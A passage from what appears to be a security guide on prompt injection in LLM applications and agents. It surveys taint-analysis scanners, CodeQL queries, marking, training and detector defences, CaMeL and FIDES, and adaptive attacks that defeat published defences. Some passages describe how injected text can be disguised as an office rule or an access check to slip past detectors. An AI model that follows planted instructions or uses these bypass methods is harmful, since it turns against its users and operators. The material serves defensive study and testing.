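One approach is to start the analysis after the model call. Early research did this for databases. According to *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, Pedro and colleagues demonstrated "prompt-to-SQL injection", in which a malicious prompt leads a model to write an unsafe query, as in the order search. Pedro's team tested five real applications by hand. Later tools searched for prompts that lead to code execution, again on a few dozen applications at most.

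He and colleagues generalise the idea to "prompt-to-anything injection". Their tool, TaintP2X, treats the model's output as the source and works in three stages:

1. It looks for calls to 97 known model interfaces. Many developers wrap these in functions of their own, so the tool also shows the surrounding code to a language model, which identifies the wrappers.
2. A conventional analyser follows the output to any of 236 sinks, which run code or commands, touch files, query databases or make network requests.
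3. A language model discards paths where the prompt is fixed text that no outsider can influence, and paths where the program checks the output adequately.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities (77.1%). Two earlier tools found 17 and 7, partly because they couldn't analyse many of the programs at all. TaintP2X did worse when the sink was a database, as in the order search, finding four of seven.

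He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 open-source projects, each with at least 50 GitHub stars, and reported 101 paths in 75 of them. In 74 of those projects the paths led to the execution of code or commands, and in one to a database. They submitted 40 issues to the developers, who confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. The other 33 may be false alarms, or the maintainers may not have answered, so seven is a minimum and 101 an upper estimate of the real vulnerabilities the scan found. In a separate count, He and colleagues reviewed the alarms themselves and judged 78 real and 36 false. They also counted four real flaws that the tool had discarded, but only among paths its own analyser had already found, and nobody checked the thousands of projects in which it found nothing.

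The third stage is difficult because the tool has to judge whether apparent safeguards work, as two of the confirmed paths show. An add-on for the image generator ComfyUI searches model-written Python code for forbidden functions before running it, but the list was incomplete, so the model could write to files through a function that wasn't on it. The coding tool gpt-engineer checks that a file's path begins with the project folder, but does so before resolving steps such as "go up one folder", so the model could write outside that folder.

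TaintP2X (He et al.) leaves that judgement to a language model and assumes that the developers are honest. A dishonest contributor could write a comment that causes the model to accept a useless check.

The shop can fix its order search with parameterized queries. The model fills in a form with a product word and a month, and the program passes both to the database as parameters. Placeholders do work here, because the model's output goes to a parser. The customer number must come from the record the application loaded, so that a stranger can't request someone else's orders.

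### Which text reached the output

TaintP2X doesn't determine which of the texts in a prompt influenced the output. Two other tools address this using reach. A placeholder reaches the output if the output visibly uses its content, by copying or rewording it or by basing a decision, number or format on it. In the order search, the email reaches the output when "the blue lamp" becomes part of the condition. The sender's display name normally doesn't, because it is irrelevant to the search.

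Xu, Cheng and colleagues built the first of these tools, PRISM, from 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and an output, taken from real Python programs. They sorted the ways in which a model uses a text into 25 labels, such as translation, summary, yes-or-no decision and code. Four labels mean that the text doesn't reach the output: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. Three models from different companies label each pair independently, discuss their differences, and keep a label if at least two agree. The summary of the call is then

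output is tainted ⇔ some placeholder is tainted and has at least one label outside those four.

In the whole collection, 7% of the placeholders didn't reach the output. For those that did, PRISM has a language model read the code after the call and decide whether the output reaches the dangerous function. The table shows its best result on the 353 pairs. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, recall is the share of real flows the tool reports, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

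| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| One model judges the whole route at once (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The percentages for PRISM imply seven missed flows and 39 false alarms, but the paper's error analysis counts 17 of each, and the two sets of figures can't both be right. The labels can have removed only a fraction of the 243 false alarms, because the most common of the four non-reaching labels, "ignored", applied to 30 of the 353 pairs. Most of the gain must come from reading the code after the call, which the method that flags every pair doesn't do.

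The second tool, *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), replaces the labelling models with a much faster and cheaper measurement. A single labelling model takes about 13 seconds and costs four cents per placeholder, while Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. Sightline uses attention, the weights a model gives earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, only attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Text that nothing attends to therefore can't influence the output, at least to first order, meaning for very small changes to the text. Xu, Li and colleagues proved this in the proof checker Lean.

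The reverse doesn't hold. A model attends to a lot of text that it never uses, and a passage that gets very little attention can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention go with real use, and gives each placeholder a score. It then needs a threshold below which it drops a flow, and sets this by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any score. The calibration data come from n groups of related repositories. Sightline draws one true flow at random from each group and takes the k-th lowest score as its threshold, where

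k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and α is the share of true flows that the user is willing to miss. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new true flow comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, it scores below the tenth-lowest with a probability of at most 10 in 1,001.

Xu, Li and colleagues tested Sightline with four small open models, on calls from 2,103 groups of repositories that it had not seen in training. At the 1% target, Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows, depending on the model, while the best competing method removed 22.4% to 37.7%. When the threshold came from a different collection of programs, Sightline still removed 43.8% to 60.1%. In a separate test, it reported all 476 flows in which the output contained a planted word or number. It can also analyse calls to closed models by having an open model read the recorded prompt and answer.

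These gains are smaller for a reviewer than they sound. Only 12% to 14% of the placeholders in the new programs didn't reach the output, so removing about half of those eliminates roughly five to nine of every hundred alarms that the "taint everything" assumption raises at the model call. Sightline also needs a recorded call, so a reviewer can't run it on source code alone. Xu, Li and colleagues had no production recordings and used a model to generate plausible values for the placeholders.

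### Reach under attack

Reach describes what happened in one call with one set of values, and an attacker will choose different values. In ordinary emails, the display name never reaches the search condition, so a tool that learns from ordinary calls will drop that flow and not alert the reviewer. The alert would have been correct, because a stranger can set their display name to an instruction and the model may follow it.

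PRISM's results show this problem to a small degree. Its labels describe calls with ordinary values, while the human reviewers considered what an attacker could do with the same placeholder. Of the 30 pairs in which a model had ignored the text, the reviewers judged four exploitable.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues tested PRISM on six real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, running the attack against the code before and after each repair. PRISM classified all 12 cases correctly. After the repairs, the model ignored the attacker's text in five cases and refused in one, and PRISM counted the flow as closed. That is correct for the attack tested, but the same model might react differently to a reworded one.

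Sightline's 1% likewise depends on new calls resembling the calibration data, and an attacker who writes an email to defeat the shop's software is trying to produce a call that differs from that data. The problem is smaller when software computes reach during each call to block actions by trust labels, because it then analyses the attacker's actual text. A review before release should keep the pessimistic assumption that any outside text can steer the model, and use reach only to decide which alarms to read first.

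### A scanner for agents

The scanner in *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) looks for passwords left in files and careless configuration as well as dangerous code. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and a configuration file lists the tool servers and their permissions. Agent Audit reads these files and flags, for example, a server with access to the whole disk. It also flags code that inserts user input into a system prompt.

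Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 81% of them, untrusted input flowed to a sensitive operation. These are familiar flaws in ordinary code, but a model can now trigger them.

Agent Audit assigns each finding a confidence score. A dangerous operation starts at 0.90 if it is inside a function the model can call, and at 0.55 otherwise. If the function contains a recognised check, the tool multiplies the score by 0.20, and it hides findings below 0.30. The recognised checks include parameterised queries, which stop SQL injection, but also type checks, which don't. If the order search ran in a function the model can call and checked only that the condition was a string, these rules would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.18 and hide the finding.

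On a benchmark with 42 vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Among general-purpose scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both without false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and more than half of it lies outside what the general scanners look for, with 12 entries for exposed credentials and 10 for MCP configuration. The comparison shows that scanners need additional rules for agents, but it provides less evidence about tracing language through a program. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. In the shop's software, one function might fetch the email, another assemble the prompt and a third run the query. The scanner could flag the third, because it treats every function's inputs as suspect, but it couldn't show the reviewer that the text came from a stranger.

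### Two CodeQL queries

Most teams will encounter this kind of analysis through tools they already use. CodeQL is GitHub's analysis engine, and each of its "queries" searches code for one type of flaw. GitHub files its prompt injection query under CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the industry's catalogue of software flaws. *CWE-1427* defines the flaw as building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's directives. The tool by He et al. covers the model's output instead, and the catalogue lists failure to validate that output separately, as CWE-1426.

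GitHub added an experimental prompt injection query for Python to CodeQL in February 2026 (*CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy*, 2026). A more important query, for JavaScript and TypeScript, followed in July (*CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)*, 2026). It reports user-controlled text that flows into a system prompt. The query's help page, *System prompt injection*, rates its precision as high and its severity as 7.8 out of 10, and says it also covers text in the descriptions of an agent's tools. According to the same page, the query is in the default suite, which code scanning runs by default (*CodeQL query help for JavaScript and TypeScript*).

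Static analysis can look for code that puts user input into the system prompt, a flaw that is easy to recognise. In GitHub's example, a program takes a persona, such as "pirate", from the web address and adds it to the system prompt. There is rarely a good reason to let visitors write there, so most alerts will be worth reading.

GitHub suggests two repairs. One is a deterministic control that compares the persona with a fixed list and rejects everything else. The other moves the persona into a user message and tells the model, in the system prompt, to follow no other instructions in that message. Either repair clears the alert, but with the second, the visitor's text still reaches the model, and the protection depends on how well the provider has trained the model to prioritize the system prompt over user messages. A reviewer should know which repair the developer chose before closing the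 ticket.

GitHub treats user text in ordinary prompts differently. The July release notes mention a separate "user-prompt-injection sink", but list only the system-prompt query as new in this area. The draft code behind the release, by the GitHub user BazookaMusic (2026), in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*, also contained a query for ordinary prompts. Its low precision rating kept it out of all the standard suites, so a team would have to select it deliberately. BazookaMusic proposed the same split for Python, to replace the experimental query from February.

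The second query's low rating makes sense because nearly every chatbot puts what the user types into a user message, and the query would report it each time. Even GitHub's corrected version of the persona example passes the visitor's question straight into a user message, which is the pattern this query looks for. On the support assistant, every email would raise an alarm. The alarm would be accurate, since each email can steer the model, but the developer couldn't fix the problem without removing the feature.

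The draft lets developers silence the second query by calling the model through OpenAI's guardrails library, a set of filters that inspect the input. BazookaMusic concedes that a developer could misconfigure the filters or that they might not cover a given attack. The draft doesn't count such filters as protection for system prompts, because their verdicts vary. A team that installs the library to clear its alerts therefore loses the query's list of flows.

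That list is the best reason to run the second query. BazookaMusic notes that data often reaches a prompt by routes that aren't obvious. The shop could run the query once, when it draws up its threat model, and compare the results with its table of channels. Finding a path that starts in the account page's delivery instructions would justify the hour spent dismissing the others.

### After a clean scan

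A scan without findings means that the tool found no path from the sources it knows to the sinks it knows. The support assistant's sources and sinks could both be missing from the tool's lists. CodeQL's examples start from a web request, but the shop's emails arrive through a mail library, and the delivery instructions come from the shop's own database. If the tool doesn't count these as sources, it won't report a path from them. For sinks, the draft queries cover a handful of providers' libraries, so they may miss model calls that a team makes through its own wrapper.

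A tool's recall gives a rough estimate of how many flawed applications pass its scan. Suppose one in ten applications has a flaw of the type that TaintP2X looks for, and the tool finds 77% of them and never flags a sound application. Of 1,000 applications, 900 sound ones and 23 flawed ones would pass, so about 2.5% of those with a clean scan would still have the flaw. For databases, the tool found four out of seven flaws, and at that rate the figure is about 4.6%. The true figures may be worse, because the 35 test cases were already known vulnerabilities.

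The refund email is a more basic problem, because it leads only to a well-formed call to the shop's refund function. That function isn't among TaintP2X's 236 sinks, because no general tool can detect that calling it costs money. All the scanners in this section could report no problems in the original assistant.

The shop has to supply that knowledge itself. CodeQL lets users write their own queries, so a developer could declare the refund function a sink, the model's output a source, and the comparison of the order with the sender's record the only check that ends a path. The query would report nothing while the comparison was in place. If a programmer deleted it while tidying up, the scan would report the open path before the change went live. The query can't verify that the comparison is correct, so a person still has to read that code, and the tester still has to send a refund call for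 Ben's order from Anna's session.

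## Experiments on the recommended defences

A custom query or a hand-written refund call can show that a safeguard is still in place, but assessors also have to recommend in their report which safeguards to build. Some commonly recommended safeguards make the model less likely to follow planted text, and others limit the harm when it does. Researchers have tested both kinds, mostly on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, travel bookings, bank payments and Slack messages.

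*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses a version of the benchmark that combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 attacked cases. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The share of completed tasks is the agent's utility, and the share of achieved goals is the attack success rate. The standard attack is a fixed text that the benchmark's designers wrote in 2024.

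### Marking, training and filtering

Marking untrusted text is the easiest recommendation to implement. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to do it. Delimiting puts symbols before and after a document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character. Encoding converts the text to Base64, a way of writing data in letters and digits. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

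Hines and colleagues tested defences on 1,000 synthetic documents, each telling the model to forget its task and answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking didn't affect scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered those scores sharply with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not with GPT-4.

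Google's tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggest that inserting a marker every eight characters worked mainly because it broke up the tokens of the trigger phrases. If so, the protection depends on how the attack is worded rather than on the model recognising where the text came from.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same techniques on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany. Datamarking reduced the average attack success rate only from 29.87% to 19.90%. Encoding reduced it to 0.08%, but the model often gave meaningless answers because it couldn't decode the documents, which also made it very hard to attack.

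The research methods StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune the model itself on attack examples, so that it learns to ignore instructions in the part of the input reserved for data. In the CISPA tests, StruQ reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3 to 0.47% and SecAlign reduced it to 8.33%. Commercial models have also become more resistant. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, with no added defence, carried out AgentDojo's fixed attack in only 0.3% of cases.

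A detector is a separate classifier, usually a small one, that reads each email or document before the agent does and removes or blocks whatever it labels as an injection. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely on all five models in the main tests by Ma and colleagues. But PIGuard and a similar detector from Protect AI also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a similar loss from AgentDojo's own tests, where a detector's false alarms reduced GPT-4o's utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. With losses this large, the shop's clerks would have to answer much of the mail themselves.

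### An attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, each with a method chosen to suit it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences address prompt injection and two address jailbreaks.

Each attack runs in rounds, as in Jannawar's tool, and the best-scoring texts shape the next round. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways:

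- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens
- reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to write attacks
- a search in which a language model rewrites the most successful texts
- a competition with more than 500 human participants

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the input | Above 95% |
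| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text makes a test model fail to repeat a secret key | Every case tested |

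Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

Many of the successful texts don't look like attacks. One that got past Protect AI's detector reads like an office rule that anyone who moves a calendar entry must also delete a tracking file. One that beat Prompt Sandwiching presents the attacker's steps as an access check that the agent must complete before doing the user's task. The attack on MELON tells the model to behave normally if it is only summarising, which is its task in MELON's second run. A detector strict enough to reject all such notes would also reject a lot of genuine office mail.

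The reported rates did not hold up on retesting because the original tests were too easy. Many developers had used fixed collections of old attacks, and some had built similar examples into the defence itself. Others had used general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers made the same mistake years earlier with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of weak attacks failed and only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful robustness.

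The study deliberately favours the attacker. It tested whether each defence could be broken, whatever the effort, and the search attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so PIGuard's 71% isn't proof that it is better than its rivals. The human attacks were stronger than the automated ones. On a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

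A stranger who emails the shop can judge an attack only by the reply and any refund. Ma and colleagues tested almost exactly this attacker. Their program, AutoDojo, has a language model rewrite an injection for six rounds. The only feedback is whether the injection worked, and the program has no information about which defence is running or what the user asked for.

After six rounds with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of attacks that PIGuard let through rose from 0% to 28.0%. The share rose from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a model that removes instructions from documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash was harder to attack, and PIGuard's rate rose only to 4.6%. Depending on the attacker and the agent's model, PIGuard has let through 0%, 4.6%, 28% and 71% of attacks.

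Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address. Others name the action but not the details, such as "pay the bill in this file". In the vaguest, the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases with the vaguest requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. The adapted attack got past PIGuard in 54.2% of cases with the vaguest requests and 17.3% with fully specified ones.

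The shop's mailbox assistant has a very vague task, because the developer tells it to deal with whatever customers write. An attacker can phrase an injected instruction as an ordinary request, and a detector that looks for suspicious commands will miss it.

### Six design patterns

The other recommendations assume that some planted text will get through. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a strict version of the rule that an agent should have fewer privileges after reading untrusted text. Once the agent has read such text, it must be impossible for the text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least partly.

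| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong listed action chosen, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
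| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; a second, without tools, reads the untrusted text; ordinary code passes values between them | Change those values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

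For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the first and last patterns. In the support assistant, the model would read an email and choose from a short list of actions, such as refunding a lost parcel, sending a help article or passing the case to a clerk. The application would then remove the email and have the model write the reply using only the order data and the chosen action. This would address replies that promise undeserved refunds, which the refund checks don't cover, because the customer's demands would no longer be in the model's input when it writes the reply. The customer's question would be missing too, so the replies would be more generic.

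The paper applies the patterns to ten applications as worked examples but reports no measurements. The evidence on the patterns' drawbacks comes from systems that implement them.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns and tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. A clerk at the shop might, for example, ask an agent to send Anna the tracking number from the courier's latest email.

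1. A planning model receives only the clerk's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the courier's email, extracts the number, looks up Anna's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the courier's email and returns the tracking number.
4. The interpreter stores the number with a label that records its source and who may read it.
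5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the labels and can refuse the call.

The planning model never reads the courier's email, so an instruction hidden there can't add a tool call or change the order of the calls. It can still change the tracking number, so Anna may receive a false one. If the program had also taken Anna's address from the email, an attacker could have redirected the message. The labels are there so that a policy can block customer data from being sent to an address from an untrusted source.

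The separation is weaker when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on such a task. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which carried out whatever instructions the document contained. With the policies switched off, the injection succeeded. In another category of tasks, 138 of 141 injections succeeded without policies when the agent ran on MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, the system blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

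Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are also hard to protect this way, because they must locate each button from an untrusted image. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a fake cookie banner and an attack on the pixels of a screenshot both defeated the added checks.

### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL and several competing systems on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. They tested each system on 13,935 attacked cases, using AgentDojo's standard attack.

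| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL let through 0.14% of the attacks, and 17 of the 20 that succeeded were against a single model. Its completion rate on ordinary tasks was 34.5 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's, a relative loss of 58%. Many of the small models failed to write working programs. With one of them, Granite-4.2-8B, 68% of attempts ended without a working program, even though CaMeL allows up to ten rounds of repair.

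Larger models don't reliably write better programs. Xu and colleagues found no significant trend with capability across all 15 models, although in the Gemma-4 family the share of attempts without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew. In tests by Ma and colleagues on five other commercial and open models, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced utility the most on four of them. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code that reads a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must first document the exact format of every tool's results (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). *AttriGuard* (2026) also measured delays for CaMeL and IPIGuard that were one to two orders of magnitude longer than for an undefended agent, which took 11 to 14 seconds per task. Even the shortest of those delays, about two minutes, would drive away customers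 in a live chat, though customers who write by email would hardly notice it.

### Who writes the rules

The other systems in the table also enforce rules in ordinary code, but the agent's own model writes the rules, so the enforcement is only as good as those rules. Progent has the model draft a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and update it as the task proceeds. IPIGuard has it draw up a graph of the planned calls, and DRIFT has it write a planned sequence of calls with a checklist of arguments.

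Xu and colleagues found that mistakes in a list of permissions let attacks in, whereas mistakes in a CaMeL program mostly make the task fail. Progent's permissions let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. In the Qwen3 family, Progent's attack success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, roughly in step with the undefended agent's rate, because larger models followed the injected instructions more often. No attacks succeeded against DRIFT on four models, but it completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks on each of them.

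In their own system, CapLite, the model no longer writes the rules. Code sorts the tools into those that read and those that change something, based on their names and descriptions. The model commits to its list of changes before it reads any outside text. A change can go ahead only if the user's request states every recipient, amount, account and web address exactly. If the request only describes a recipient, such as "my landlord", the user must confirm it, and the tests counted those tasks as failures. CapLite does not protect the body of a message.

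Studies disagree about how much Progent reduces utility. Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most seven percentage points in ordinary tasks, while Xu and colleagues measured almost 16. Narisetty and colleagues, who used one weak open model, saw utility under attack fall from 47.5% to 20.8% on the Slack tasks, with about 15 times as many model calls. Their adaptive attack against Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack, but they warn that the adaptive attack may have been weak. AutoDojo's rewritten attacks got through Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini.

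### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. The model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read. FIDES doesn't need a complete plan in advance.

For two pieces of data x and y, with permitted readers R(x) and R(y), the combined rule for readers is

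R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Anna and the staff may read Anna's record, and Ben and the staff may read Ben's, then only the staff may receive a message based on both. If either record is untrusted, so is the message. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against two kinds of policy. One allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the choice to take it. The other allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

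Under these rules, an agent that reads one email from a stranger could do very little afterwards. FIDES therefore keeps the email in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool, or ask a second model without tools a question about it, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. If the answer can only be yes or no, the stranger can influence the agent by only one bit, which the policy can accept for some actions.

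FIDES guarantees that data doesn't flow directly to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. An observer could still infer some information from which tools the agent used, but this leak is much smaller.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies. The table shows the tasks completed when there was no attack.

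| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In the paper's headline result, FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same policies switched on. It completes an average of 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the basic agent without policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policies doubles to 16 points.

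Banking and Slack lose the most because more than 40% of their tasks depend on information the agent reads during the task, such as the payee on a bill. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 defences and found that most can't support such tasks.

The zero also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's injection tasks targeted it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could arrive. If a shop forgot about the delivery instructions and labelled them as trusted, FIDES would let them steer the agent.

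### Gaps in the benchmarks

AgentDojo's automatic scoring sometimes counts failed attacks as successes. Costa and colleagues checked the recorded successes and found some in which a policy had blocked the tool call. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the scoring counted an attack in CaMeL's original evaluation because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word. Three or four recorded successes may therefore all be false, and an assessor who relies on such small numbers should read the individual cases.

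Coverage is a larger problem. The 13% gap that Chang and colleagues found across nine benchmarks means that the benchmarks miss 19 of the 144 possible pairs of values on the study's nine dimensions. They miss 15 of the 36 pairs (42%) that combine two less common values. Making a benchmark larger doesn't help much with coverage. One contains 208,095 attack texts from a public competition, but they cover only four scenarios.

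To test whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo's workspace tasks and had a model produce a variant of each. Every variant takes effect only when a condition is met, stays on the user's topic, and changes only the content of an expected action or answer. They tested both sets on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent low-cost model from OpenAI. None of the 40 original attacks succeeded, with or without a defence. Of the variants, 17.5% succeeded against the undefended model, 20% against MELON, 7.5% against a small detector and 2.5% against CaMeL. The model completed 40% of the tasks with the detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions, 7.5% of the variants also succeeded, but the model completed 90% of the tasks.

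The undefended model's 17.5% is only seven cases out of 40, with an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 33%. The interval for the small detector, with three cases, is about 2% to 20%, so it may not have helped at all. The generator could also rewrite the user's request, so the variants differ from the originals in more than the attack. The important result is that the success rate rose from zero. By the formula for clean runs, 40 failed attacks in a row would have limited the success rate to about 7%, but only for attacks like those 40.

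Cui and colleagues compared prompt injection attacks on research tasks and on real applications. They collected more than 200 system prompts from GPTs, the custom chatbots that people publish on OpenAI's platform, and picked 30 at random. They also used seven standard research tasks, such as classifying a text. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded in 32.04% of cases against the real prompts and 11.86% against the research tasks. They attribute the difference to the openness of real chatbots. A planted request looks out of place in a task that only outputs "spam" or "not spam", but it can pass for a second question in a general assistant.

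The 37 real-world applications mentioned in the abstract include the seven research tasks. The other 30 were prompts from real applications, which Cui and colleagues replayed on their own models without the applications' tools or filters. A second model counted an attack as successful if the answer was relevant to the planted task and not a refusal. The study is therefore good evidence that the system prompt matters, but weaker evidence about deployed products.

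In the same paper, planted requests for harmless content succeeded in 48.44% of cases on Llama 3, while requests for harmful content succeeded in 13.29%. Simple attack phrasings succeeded more often than elaborate ones, at 39.71% against 24.63%. A test suite full of elaborate attempts to obtain forbidden content will therefore make the support assistant look safer than it is, because a model has no reason to refuse a refund request on principle.

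### From a benchmark score to one application

If a vendor offers the shop a detector with a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, the assessor can conclude that it stops AgentDojo's attack texts on the models the vendor tested. Newer models resist most of those texts without a detector, so the result may be weak evidence that the detector works. A poor score is more informative. If six rewrites defeat a filter in a quarter of cases, the shop should expect someone who emails it repeatedly to get past the filter.

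The percentage doesn't transfer to a particular application. Cui and colleagues used the same models and attacks on all 30 real prompts, and on Llama 3 the attacks succeeded 65.95% of the time against the most vulnerable prompt, twice the average. The shop can't tell from the published figures where its own prompt would fall, but it can find out by running the penetration tester's emails against its own assistant, with several rounds of rewriting.

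Results for CaMeL and FIDES transfer differently because their protection depends on conditions that an assessor can check. The labels must cover every field that an outsider can write to, the policies must cover every tool that can do harm, and the request that starts the work must be trustworthy. The mailbox fails the last condition because the request is the stranger's email. If the shop installed CaMeL and passed each incoming email to the planning model as the user's request, the stranger's email would determine the program that the model writes. The developer would instead have to write one plan for each kind of request and use the model only to sort emails and extract order numbers.

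Utility figures also show that a design can lose legitimate tasks, but they don't reliably predict how many a particular application will lose. AgentDojo's tasks are more varied than those in a support mailbox, so a design that loses half of them might lose very few refund requests, or nearly all of them if customers never quote order numbers. The shop can measure this before it buys anything by running a few hundred old emails through the proposed design and counting how many would end up with a clerk.

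## Case reports of vulnerabilities in deployed products

Beyond benchmarks, researchers have found prompt injections that worked in deployed products, and the best of their reports trace the attack from an outsider's text to the resulting harm. Three well-documented cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, so comparing them shows what each fix left open. Another concerns Cline, a coding tool.

A vendor can fix a prompt injection flaw by changing how the application handles text, for instance by adding a filter, or by limiting what the model can read or do. It can also block the route by which data leaves the application.

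### EchoLeak

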